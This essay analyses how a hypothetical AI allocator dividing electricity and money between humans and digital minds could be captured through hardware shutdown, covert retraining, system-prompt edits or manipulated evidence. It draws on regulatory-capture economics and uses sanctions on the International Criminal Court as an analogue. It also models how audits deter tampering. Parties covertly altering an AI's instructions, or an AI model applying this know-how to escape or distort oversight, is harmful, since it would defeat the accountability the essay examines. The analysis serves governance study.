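# Capture of an AI allocator: who controls the machine that divides resources between humans and digital minds

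## The AI allocator, the two sides and the three ways to control it

An AI allocator is a hypothetical AI system with authority to divide resources between humans and digital minds. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. Examples would include an AI system that could suffer and a faithful simulation of a human brain. Whether any digital mind exists yet is disputed. The idea of an allocator belongs to a small philosophical literature on what might happen if digital minds became numerous and wanted the same electricity and money as people.

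The main worry about an AI allocator is capture, which happens when a party subject to a decision-maker's rulings lastingly shifts them away from the decision-maker's stated purpose and towards the party's own interest. Human regulators are sometimes captured too. But the parties would have ways to influence an AI allocator that they do not have with a human official, because somebody would own the computers it ran on, somebody could alter its software, and somebody would supply the evidence it read.

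### Why digital minds might claim large shares

Estimates of when digital minds might arrive depend on how strictly they are defined. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The median estimates were a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, though the survey probably drew too many people who already considered the subject important. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, a steady personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. By that looser definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

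*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains in detail why the number of digital minds matters. Software can be copied exactly and quickly given the hardware, so a digital population could grow within a fraction of a human lifetime by an amount that would take humans centuries. Each copy would probably also need few resources to sustain. The paper supposes that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy, leaving aside any difference in quality of life. Shulman and Bostrom also think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

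A super-beneficiary is a being that gets far more well-being from each unit of resources than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom use this term instead of the philosopher Robert Nozick's older "utility monster", which they consider pejorative. Their list of nine routes to that status includes copying, speed, needing few resources to live, pleasures that boredom never dulls, and preferences that take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some of these routes work only on one theory of what makes a life go well. Needing few resources to live works on nearly every theory, so rejecting the star example does not defeat the argument.

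Caviola and Saad's respondents were more doubtful. They were asked what share of all digital welfare would belong, ten years after the first digital mind, to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some thought such minds would be too hard to build within ten years, some saw no commercial reason to build them, and some doubted that "1,000 times" means anything here. Others replied that even a few such minds would account for nearly all welfare. The survey question is narrower than Shulman and Bostrom's claim, however, because it covers only minds with this very large capacity. A billion digital minds of ordinary capacity, each using little power, would make much the same demand on resources.

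The demand does not need utilitarian premises either. If a state pays every person an equal basic income and digital minds qualify, the payment falls below what a human can live on as the copies multiply. If the state instead pays wherever a given sum does the most good, the money buys a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, to avoid both results, a society would have to favour humans over beings with an equal or greater claim, restrict how digital minds reproduce, or do some of each.

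### The 99.99/0.01 proposal

Their way out is a compromise. They compare three policies:

- (A) all resources go to humans;
- (B) all resources go to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, should rate C about 99.99% as good as B. An ordinary human might rate C more than 90% as good as A. An economy full of digital minds would be so many orders of magnitude richer than today's that a ten-thousandth of it would still make every human wealthy. Before anybody knows which side will prevail, both have reason to make C more likely and A and B less likely.

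The second rating depends entirely on how much wealth there is. If policy C were applied to a data centre that draws 100 megawatts today, the human share would be ten kilowatts, enough for a handful of houses. So in a poor world the ratio can't be used to settle disputes one at a time, and somebody has to specify which pool of resources it covers and from what date. The size of the human share is also unsettled. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider several minimum shares for humanity. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008% of the whole. Another, which they think is harder to defend, is 10%, more than ten thousand times as much.

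Even if the two sides agreed on a number, they would still have to decide whether a given system is a super-beneficiary or a clever program with no welfare, and whether a million copies count a million times. The answers would change as both populations changed, so one founding treaty could not settle them. Whichever side ended up stronger would always have a reason to reopen the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom say the greater challenge is to find an arrangement that stably keeps either party from trampling the other afterwards. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the deal. The other obvious option is an arbiter.

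### Why an AI, and which side it resembles

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using advanced AI for the "neutral arbitration of factual disagreements", which could rescue treaties that now fail because nobody can agree on what counts as a breach. They also imagine "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Another reason to use an AI is speed. If a digital claimant lives a thousand years for each of ours, a six-month hearing before a human court would last five centuries for it. Human judges would also have a conflict of interest, because each of them belongs to one of the parties.

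Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of governance have always presumed that governors and governed have comparable minds. A human panel ruling on minds that outthink it would break that presumption, and so would an AI whose reasoning the humans under its authority could not follow. Bostrom and Shulman themselves caution that building an honest and objective AI may first require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Humans would then have trouble verifying the AI's honesty, and experts who had verified it might still fail to convince everybody else.

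A deeper problem than verification is that an AI allocator is not a third party either. It is a digital system that needs chips and power, as the digital claimants do, and its makers might have built it from the same model as some of them. If it had interests of its own, a ruling that digital minds deserve more would be a ruling in its own favour. It might well have none, since a program can presumably weigh evidence without any welfare at stake, but humans who lost a case could not easily be sure. The allocator would also have ties to the human side, because humans made it and at present own the machines it would depend on to run.

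Unlike an AI allocator, a human judge in that position would at least remain the same person from one day to the next. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rests much of its case on this difference. Humans have a permanent aversion to losing status, liberty or bodily integrity, and institutions rely on it to keep officials in line. Anyone with access to a digital system can upgrade it, attack it or instruct it to change its characteristics. The paper's remedy is to embed AI systems in complete networks of human moral agency. That is sensible advice for a tax office, but when an AI divides resources between humans and digital minds, it would put one of the two sides in charge of supervising the allocator.

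### Hardware, retraining and input

Imagine several million digital minds living in a data centre with a supply of 100 megawatts. A cold spell leaves the nearby town short of power, and the town asks for 40 of those megawatts. The minds object that they would have to run at about 60% of their normal speed. The allocator, whose servers are in the same building, has two days to decide.

**Hardware control** is the power to run, slow or switch off the machines and services on which the allocator depends. In this dispute, the owner of the building schedules maintenance on the allocator's servers for exactly those two days. The allocator issues no ruling, so the default division stands, meaning the division of resources that applies while the allocator is stopped or in dispute. If the default leaves all 100 megawatts with the data centre, the town loses without a hearing. The owner can prevent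 a ruling but cannot choose what it says, so the值 of this power depends on whom the default favours. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI cannot run without computing power, and they expect AI agents with long-term goals to guard their resources carefully for that reason. They present this dependence as a way for law to discipline AI agents, but the owner of the building could also use it to threaten an allocator.

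**Retraining control** is the power to change the allocator's weights or its standing instructions. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training sets them by running the model on examples, measuring how far each output falls from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. A developer can change a finished model's behaviour by training it further on new examples. It is quicker to change the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user speaks to it. In the electricity dispute, the contractor that maintains the allocator adds one sentence to the system prompt, an instruction to treat digital minds' reports of distress as unproven. The allocator then gives the town its 40 megawatts, in a written ruling that looks as careful as its earlier ones.

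Anyone allowed to see that sentence could read it and object. A change to the weights only alters numbers, and nobody can simply read a bias from them. Changing the weights is less precise, though. As Arbel and colleagues observe, a model's objectives emerge from its training, prompts and accumulated memories together, and no human fully controls or observes that combination. Somebody who retrains an allocator to favour heating over computation might succeed, or might produce a model that neglects digital minds in cases the trainer never thought about.

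**Input control** is the power to shape the evidence and arguments that the allocator receives. Suppose the only record of what happens to the minds at 60% speed is a log that the minds write themselves, and they exaggerate. The allocator then gets the answer wrong, even though its hardware and weights are intact and it follows its rules faithfully. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on one copy of a digital mind to find its weaknesses, then use the perfected attack on all the other exact copies. In the same way, a party with a copy of the allocator could try ten thousand versions of an argument on it before the hearing and submit the one that worked.

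Humans could also exercise input control earlier, when digital minds are trained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the pressure on AI developers to train their systems to prefer servitude, or to deny that they are sentient, whether or not they are. Digital minds trained this way would give reports that weaken their own claim to resources, and even a perfectly honest allocator would believe them.

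The three powers overlap in practice. Weights are files on a disk, so the disk's owner is better placed to retrain them. Both sides could use evidence from the start, but digital minds would begin with neither machines nor access. They could gain them by purchase, by law or by breaking in.

### Who counts as a side

"Humans" and "digital minds" are convenient labels, but each covers many different parties. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave median estimates that companies would produce 65% of digital minds in the first decade and governments 15%, and they expected the United States and China to produce far more than any other country. If the same firms also ran the servers, human control of the hardware would mean control by a few companies, or by a government able to give them orders, and the people in the cold town would have no share in that control.

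Those companies may not want what the town wants. The owner in the electricity dispute may well make its money by selling the digital minds' work, and if so, it gains when they keep their 100 megawatts. A ruling for the minds could then benefit the owner, and an observer who checked only whether the allocator favoured humans or digital minds would miss who had captured it.

Counting the digital minds is harder still. Arbel and colleagues open with an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. An allocator's decision could depend on the answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a rule of one vote per running instance would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share a single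 vote with them, and that a society of humans who could copy themselves would probably adopt a similar rule. Sharing a vote would remove the reward for copying, but it could also mean treating a million minds as one voter when each of them may be able to suffer.

No digital mind currently has a recognised claim to anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article, proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have under private law. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for the emergence of digital minds, and *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* says that the field of digital minds governance does not yet exist. Under present law, humans' own lawyers would therefore present their case to an allocator, while digital minds would have to rely on whichever humans,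 if any, chose to speak for them.

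## How regulators are captured: Stigler's truck limits and the models that followed

No AI allocator exists, so the theory of capture comes from human regulators. The usual starting point is Stigler (1971), *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry that can steer the state's powers to tax, forbid and compel can make more money with regulation than without it. He was attacking a view he found deeply rooted in his profession, that governments regulate industries to protect the public and sometimes do it badly.

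Stigler argued that this can happen in a democracy, even though the losers outnumber the winners, because each loser loses too little to care. By his figures, US quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but an individual motorist had little reason to study oil policy and no chance to vote on it separately. The oil industry had a great deal at stake in that one policy, and it could offer a political party the votes and money it needed.

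Stigler also argued that the industry wanted quotas instead of cash, which would have been simpler, because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. From this he drew the general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will use it to keep newcomers out. Existing digital minds would have a similar reason to press for limits on copying if an allocator handed out electricity per head, because each new copy would shrink their share. Many humans would want the same limits. A coalition of humans and established digital minds might then be the first to capture an allocator, to the disadvantage of minds that nobody has made yet.

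### The truck limits

Before 1925 American trucks worked almost entirely inside cities. Better roads and engines then let them compete with the railways for freight between cities, and by 1930 they carried about 4% of it. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Road damage can't explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage however many stations it serves.

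Stigler then looked for the same influence across the states. He fitted this equation, once for four-wheel trucks and once for six-wheel trucks:

weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (good roads)

"Farm trucks" is the number of trucks per 1,000 people in the state's farm population. Stigler expected states with more farm trucks to have higher limits, because farmers were politically powerful and wanted to use heavy trucks. "Length of rail haul" is the average distance that the railways carried freight. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short trips, so he expected railways with long hauls to resist higher limits less. "Good roads" is the percentage of highways with a high-grade surface, which heavy trucks would damage less. All three variables were statistically significant, in the direction he expected.

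The rail-haul result could have arisen even if legislatures cared only about the public and ignored how far the railways carried their freight. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that states with long hauls may simply be the thinly populated ones, where goods have far to travel and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. Stigler's other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers, was weaker, and he said himself that the results were not robust. Within about a decade of his paper, the United States had also deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which fits poorly with a theory that industries acquire regulation and keep it. The two-station rule in Texas and Louisiana is probably better evidence for capture than the regression is.

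In the truck case, the railways got the state to hold back a rival for the same freight. This also differs from the popular picture of capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator, because the truckers were the regulated industry and they lost. An allocator would invite the same kind of capture as the truck limits, because every megawatt it gives to one claimant comes from another.

### Capture without bribery

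Bribes play a small part in the later literature. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988) calls them feasible but uncommon and lists several subtler inducements. An official may hope for a job with the regulated firm, or be friends with its managers. The firm may refrain from criticising the agency in public, or give campaign money to the politicians who oversee it. Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), also covers coercive pressure and lobbying that works by supplying information.

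Most of these inducements would not work on an AI system with no career, friends or fear of embarrassment, but supplying information still would. A regulator has to learn about an industry from somebody, and the industry itself usually knows the most. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites scholarship finding that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and so turn to experts from the regulated industry for guidance. A regulator in that position can be honest, follow every rule and still reach the industry's conclusions. An honest, rule-following allocator could likewise reach the digital minds' conclusions if their own logs were its only source of information.

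Regulators can also come to share an industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe how a regulator who deals with an industry repeatedly may begin to think like its managers and have trouble imagining another approach, perhaps without noticing. An interview about the idea in ProMarket, the Stigler Center's online magazine, gives the example of US financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, many of whom probably believed sincerely that deregulation was right. The banks may have argued their case well, or the regulators may have been so impressed by rich and clever people from Wall Street that they took them at their word.

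An AI system gets an outlook from its training, much as a regulator might from socializing with bankers. If humans wrote most of the training text, an allocator might absorb human assumptions about what counts as suffering without anybody having arranged it. If its makers built it from the same model as some of the digital claimants, it might absorb their assumptions. Carpenter and Moss would count either case as capture only if a party had deliberately brought it about for its own benefit.

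### The price of an honest report

Laffont and Tirole's model deals with a regulator who has found something out and might keep quiet about it. It has three parties. Congress sets the rules and pays everybody, an agency investigates, and a firm with a monopoly produces. Economists call Congress the principal, meaning the party on whose behalf the others are meant to act. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which for certain. The game then runs as follows:

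1. With some probability the agency discovers the truth about the firm's technology. Otherwise it learns nothing.
2. Congress announces how it will pay the firm and the agency, depending on the agency's report and on the firm's costs and output.
3. The agency and the firm may strike a secret deal.
4. The agency reports, the firm produces, and Congress pays.

The agency's discovery is hard evidence, meaning the agency can show or hide it but cannot invent it. If the agency has learned nothing, it has to report that.

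An efficient firm wants evidence of its efficiency to stay hidden from Congress. If Congress knows that the firm is efficient, it pays just enough to cover the firm's effort. If Congress doesn't know, the firm can pass itself off as inefficient, match an inefficient firm's costs with less effort, and keep the difference. That difference is the firm's stake, S. An inefficient firm gains nothing from secrecy, so when only the firm can organise to influence the agency, the only finding anyone would pay to suppress is that the firm is efficient.

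Passing money or favours to an official is also wasteful. There is a risk of prosecution, and a lavish dinner is worth less to the official than its price. In the model, the firm spends 1 + λ for each unit of benefit that reaches the agency, where λ (lambda) is the waste. The most that the agency can receive for its silence is therefore S/(1 + λ). Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency a reward r for handing over the evidence, provided that

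r ≥ S/(1 + λ).

Suppose the town and the data centre in the electricity dispute had appointed a human inspector. The inspector discovers that the data centre has enough idle machines to give up the 40 megawatts without slowing any digital mind. Hiding this is worth 60 units to the owner, but half of any bribe is lost on the way (λ is 1), so at most 30 units can reach the inspector. A reward of 30 units for reporting the idle machines matches the largest possible bribe, so it prevents bribery if the inspector reports honestly when the two are equal.

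The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can invent evidence. An inspector who could forge a list of idle machines would collect the 30 units whether or not any machines were idle. Digital records are easy to forge, so an allocator that relied on such rewards would need an independent check on what its inspectors submitted.

Congress can also protect itself by making secrecy less valuable. In the model, it gives a firm whose efficiency it can't verify a weaker incentive to cut costs, so an efficient firm gains less by posing as an inefficient one. If the stake falls from 60 to 40, the necessary reward falls from 30 to 20. But some firms then work less hard, output falls and customers pay more. Laffont and Tirole regard such distortions as the larger, hidden part of the harm from capture, because society bears them even when no official takes a bribe. The founders of an allocator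 could similarly limit how many megawatts any single ruling can move. Nobody would then gain much by corrupting one ruling, but the allocator would be slow to respond in an emergency.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, opposing interest groups can make capture worse rather than offset each other. The model includes environmentalists who want the firm to produce less because it pollutes. When Congress is poorly informed, it gives an inefficient firm weaker incentives, and output falls. The environmentalists therefore also gain when the agency hides what it knows about such a firm, so Congress has to pay the agency to be honest in more cases. Consumers who want high output have no influence, because the agency can only offer to withhold information and they benefit from disclosure. The two sides competing for an allocator's resources could both benefit from concealment, as the environmentalists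 do. If the data centre's owner had idle machines and the town had exaggerated its need for heat, neither would want an inspector to measure real consumption.

### Altering instead of inducing

Every party in this model responds to incentives. Stigler's practical advice rested on the same idea. He wrote that getting a different commission would require rewarding commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". With an AI allocator, the owner of the data centre can also alter the allocator itself rather than offer it something to change its report, and a reward of 30 for honesty is no protection against that. Even if the allocator's designers had trained it to value honest reporting above everything else, that preference would lie in its weights, and whoever controlled retraining could remove it.

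What protects the allocator in this case is the chance of getting caught. Let the gain from a bent ruling be 60 units, as before. Suppose that altering the allocator costs 5, that the penalty for a detected alteration is 100, and that the probability of detection is q. A detected alteration yields nothing, because somebody reverses the ruling. The controller, meaning the party with retraining control, gains from the alteration on average only if

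60(1 − q) > 5 + 100q.

This simplifies to 55 > 160q, so the alteration is worth making only if q is below about 0.34. An auditor who catches slightly more than a third of alterations would deter a controller who cares only about the average result. In general, with gain G, cost c and penalty P, the threshold is (G − c)/(G + P).

The threshold depends heavily on whether the controller can be punished and whether it loses the gain when caught. If nobody can punish the controller, P is zero and the threshold rises to 0.92, so auditors would have to catch more than eleven alterations in twelve. The controller could easily escape punishment if it were a government, or the only company able to keep the allocator running. If the penalty still applies but the controller keeps the gain even when caught, perhaps because the cold spell ends before anyone can reverse the ruling, the threshold is 0.55.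 The cost of the alteration hardly matters, since cutting it from 5 to zero raises the threshold only from 0.34 to 0.375.

A change to an allocator's weights also lasts until somebody removes it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), by contrast, the firm and the policymaker play repeatedly while the agency's experts serve only briefly, so the firm has to deal with a succession of people. If one alteration would swing ten rulings worth 60 units each, and discovery would undo all ten, the gain is 600 and the threshold rises to 0.85, so the auditor has to be very good or the penalty very large.

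Some legal scholars are working on how to notice such changes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from an official inventory in which US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He also proposes a rule for deciding when an update to a system amounts to amending the regulation it applies, in which case the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. An instruction to treat digital minds' reports of distress as unproven would surely count as such an amendment. Finally, he wants courts to defer to agencies because they have audited their AI systems against set standards, rather than because of their expertise, as courts did in the past.

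The dossier would raise q only if the controller could not edit it. A contractor who maintains both the allocator and its version history can alter the two together. Deference to audits would also make influence over the audit standards very valuable. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, since they are well organised and have a lot at stake. He therefore favours fewer laws aimed at particular technologies and more reliance on general principles, such as liability for harm. The danger is more direct when an agency rents its model from a vendor. The vendor controls retraining, knows the system better than the agency does, and may be the only source of the information an auditor needs. A vendor with a stake in the agency's decisions would also have a motive to capture the agency.

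### What would count as proof

People accuse regulators of capture far more often than they prove it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised the president of a railway company not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulatory agency in the United States. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have long quoted this letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

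Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should first describe the public interest specifically enough for critics to show the description wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that baseline and towards the industry, that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest. By Stigler's account, it had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938. Even there, they say, proof of the industry's intent and action is hard to find.

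Showing that a group benefited from regulation does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who warned that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. An allocator's whole job would be redistribution, so each of its rulings would leave one side better off, and the other side could always present that as evidence of capture.

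In one respect, capture of an allocator would be easier to prove than capture of a human agency. Researchers can't rerun the state legislatures of the 1930s without the railways, but anyone who had kept the allocator's earlier weights and system prompt could give the old and new versions the same thousand disputes and count how often the digital minds' share fell. That would establish the shift almost as firmly as a laboratory experiment could. Intent would be harder to establish. If a contractor retrained the allocator to write shorter rulings and this reduced the digital minds' share as a side effect, the comparison would show the same fall even though nobody had captured the allocator.

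Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. For an allocator, the natural comparison is with the default division. A town that loses a few megawatts each winter to a slightly biased allocator may still prefer it to a default that leaves the whole supply with the data centre. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms weaken a regulator instead of turning its powers on their rivals, and they think most recent complaints about capture concern this kind. The owner who scheduled maintenance for the two days when the allocator had to rule did something similar, since the owner gained from having no ruling.

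### Accountability or capture

Some people will object that human control over an AI system is simply accountability. Democracies keep expert agencies in check by letting legislatures write their mandates, courts overturn their decisions, and governments dismiss their heads. On this view, humans who can retrain an allocator or switch it off are overseeing it, and building one they could not correct would be reckless.

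This objection has a lot of law behind it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that legislatures have long given power to agencies that have more expertise than they do and that may drift from their purpose through capture or internal pressures. In the United States, Congress has to give an agency a clear guiding principle. The agency has to give its real reasons and hear from the people affected, and courts can check whether it did so even when they can't judge the technical question. Caputo would apply similar limits to AI systems, including some that are close to allocators. AI companies already use automated routers to decide how much computing power each user's request gets, and he thinks users may one day need enforceable rights to a share. He also notes that a fault in an algorithm is often easier to correct than a fault in a person. That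 is an advantage of using an AI, but someone with the access needed to correct an allocator could also use it to corrupt the allocator.

The objection is right that control is not in itself capture. Whether a change counts as capture depends on which way it shifts the rulings and who is behind it. But Congress is usually not a party to the cases decided by an agency it corrects. Laffont and Tirole even assume a Congress that cares only about total welfare, which they admit is an oversimplification. An allocator's human overseers, like human judges, would always belong to one of the parties.

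In the electricity dispute, a contractor quietly told the allocator to treat digital minds' reports of distress as unproven. Suppose instead that an elected assembly had adopted the same instruction a year earlier, after auditors caught some of the minds exaggerating their logs and advocates for the minds had a chance to reply at public hearings. The allocator would still have given the town its 40 megawatts. Most people would call the assembly's version accountability and the contractor's version capture, because the assembly acted in the open, gave reasons, and set a general rule before it knew which case would come up. These are sensible requirements for anyone who changes an allocator, and they would prevent a good deal of abuse. Even a fair procedure can produce a biased rule, though, and here the assembly's members and voters are all humans who would like cheaper electricity.

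Settling it requires the baseline that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The sentence moves the allocator away from its purpose if the minds suffer when they run slowly, and corrects an error if they don't. Disagreement on that question was one reason to want an arbiter, so the accuser can't treat it as settled. Critics of the truck limits had an easier task, because they could at least count accidents and measure damage to roads.

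In a ProMarket article, Carpenter grants that the public interest is hard to define and proposes that, for human agencies, we take it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An allocator's equivalent would be its founding charter. That would work well for the clearer questions. For example, if the charter promised humans 0.01% of a specified pool of resources, anybody could check whether they got it.

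But a charter can be the result of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that Stigler's truck limits were mostly the work of state legislatures, not of agencies applying a law. Anyone who used those statutes as the baseline would find no capture, even if the railways had arranged every one. An allocator's charter would be open to the same complaint, because humans would probably write it, perhaps before any digital mind had the legal standing to object. Digital minds could then accept that the allocator had followed its charter in every case and still argue that humans had captured it when they wrote the charter.

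## The International Criminal Court: a tribunal that depends on another party's technology

The International Criminal Court in The Hague operates under the Rome Statute of 1998. The statute lets the court try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity if the accused is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. The court has 125 members. The United States, its most powerful opponent, never joined and objects to the territorial rule because an American soldier could face trial for acts in a member country.

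The US government can't amend the court's statute, but it can forbid American companies to serve the court, and since 2025 it has moved towards doing so in stages. This is a form of hardware control. The case is only an analogue for an AI allocator, because the judges are human and rule on crimes rather than on how to divide electricity.

### Sanctions on judges and prosecutors

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the court's efforts to prosecute Americans, or citizens of allies such as Israel, without their countries' consent. The US government immediately sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. It sanctioned four judges in June 2025, then two more judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, according to Legal 500's guide for companies,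 *U.S. Sanctions The International Criminal Court Itself* (2026). It sanctioned another two judges in December, according to WTOP's *Rubio hits 2 more International Criminal Court judges with sanctions* (2025). In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to Shelton's *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (2026).

Sanctions of this kind freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports accounts of much wider effects from two judges, both of whom kept their full power to decide cases. Kimberly Prost, who is Canadian, said she lost credit cards from Dutch and Canadian issuers and then began to lose services from Amazon and Google, including the voice assistant Alexa. Nicolas Guillou,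 who is French, said he can't use any Visa or Mastercard, can't access most digital services, and can't order anything online if an American intermediary handles the sale.

### Leaving Microsoft

Khan also said in 2025 that he had lost his work email account, which Microsoft provided. Microsoft denied this, and the dispute remains unresolved.

The court's later departure from Microsoft is a separate matter and seems to have been its own choice. On 25 September 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP, relaying the Financial Times in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), reported that the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, to prepare for further sanctions. Reuters, as relayed by Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026), also reported that court officials had moved office computers to open-source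 alternatives. Anyone with a copy of an open-source program may keep running it without the maker's permission, so the court was replacing software that a supplier could withdraw with software it could keep using.

Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan called these preparations a "buffer". They included emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and the court paid staff months in advance in case its payroll failed.

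Software still needs a host, and European hosts also have reason to worry about US sanctions. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), citing the Russian state agency TASS, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had turned down new contracts with the court for fear of them. TASS is not a neutral source on the court, which has issued a warrant for Russia's president. The report is plausible, though, because US law does put companies in ProcoliX's position at risk.

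On 28 September, the court's member states moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague. They did so because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some officials and delegates away, according to the International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

### The sanctions of 9 October 2026

In July 2026 the State Department announced a campaign to "systematically disable" the court's ability to operate, as quoted in the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself.

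*United States*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reprints Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement of the government's reasons. He wrote that America never joined the court and that both its political parties have for decades rejected the idea that the court could prosecute American citizens, service members or political leaders. He accused the court of wanting more power at Americans' expense, and said the government had held back for over a year, hoping the court would change course. He said the sanctions would cut off the court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate".

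The court called this an assault on the rule of law. It also accused Washington of trying to "obstruct the course of justice", according to News' *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). Akane said the court would go on "acting only on the basis of the law and the evidence", as quoted in The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

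Many news reports said that the sanctions would take effect only after 180 days. Strictly, they began at once. The US Treasury's sanctions office put the court on its list of blocked persons the same day, in a notice that opens with an unrelated freight case, OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). It also issued four licences that permit what the listing would otherwise forbid. Legal 500 sets out their terms:

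- General Licence 13 covers the ordinary running of the court, including member states' contributions, salaries, rent and utilities. It expires on 7 April 2027.
- General Licence 14 covers telecommunications, office software, cybersecurity, data storage and cloud services, with no stated end.
- General Licence 15 covers pensions, with no stated end.
- General Licence 16 covers the care of nine detainees, also with no stated end.

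None of them helps the judges and prosecutors whom the United States had already sanctioned by name.

So the United States has left the court's software and email alone for now and put the deadline on the court's money. Cybernews quotes Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, who reads Licence 14 as an attempt to avoid giving European governments another reason to abandon American technology. Rubio had reportedly told diplomats in July to push back against talk of a "kill switch", meaning an order to American companies to disable their services for European customers. Using such a switch even once would hurt a government whose companies want to keep foreign customers. This restrains the government only if there are other customers who might be frightened away.

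Banking has become the court's most urgent problem. According to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, which summarises reports by the Associated Press and JusticeInfo, diplomats hope to find a solution by mid-February, and one option is for the European Central Bank to handle the court's funds.

### A deadline instead of an instruction

Licence 13 lets Washington influence the court without dictating a ruling. The State Department says it may adjust the licence depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on its concerns. Rubio's October statement did not list specific demands, but everybody involved can guess what would count as progress. Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump* says officials have reportedly asked the court to drop its investigation of Israeli leaders. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the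 six months an ultimatum and argues that meeting the demands would let the US government decide whom the court can prosecute.

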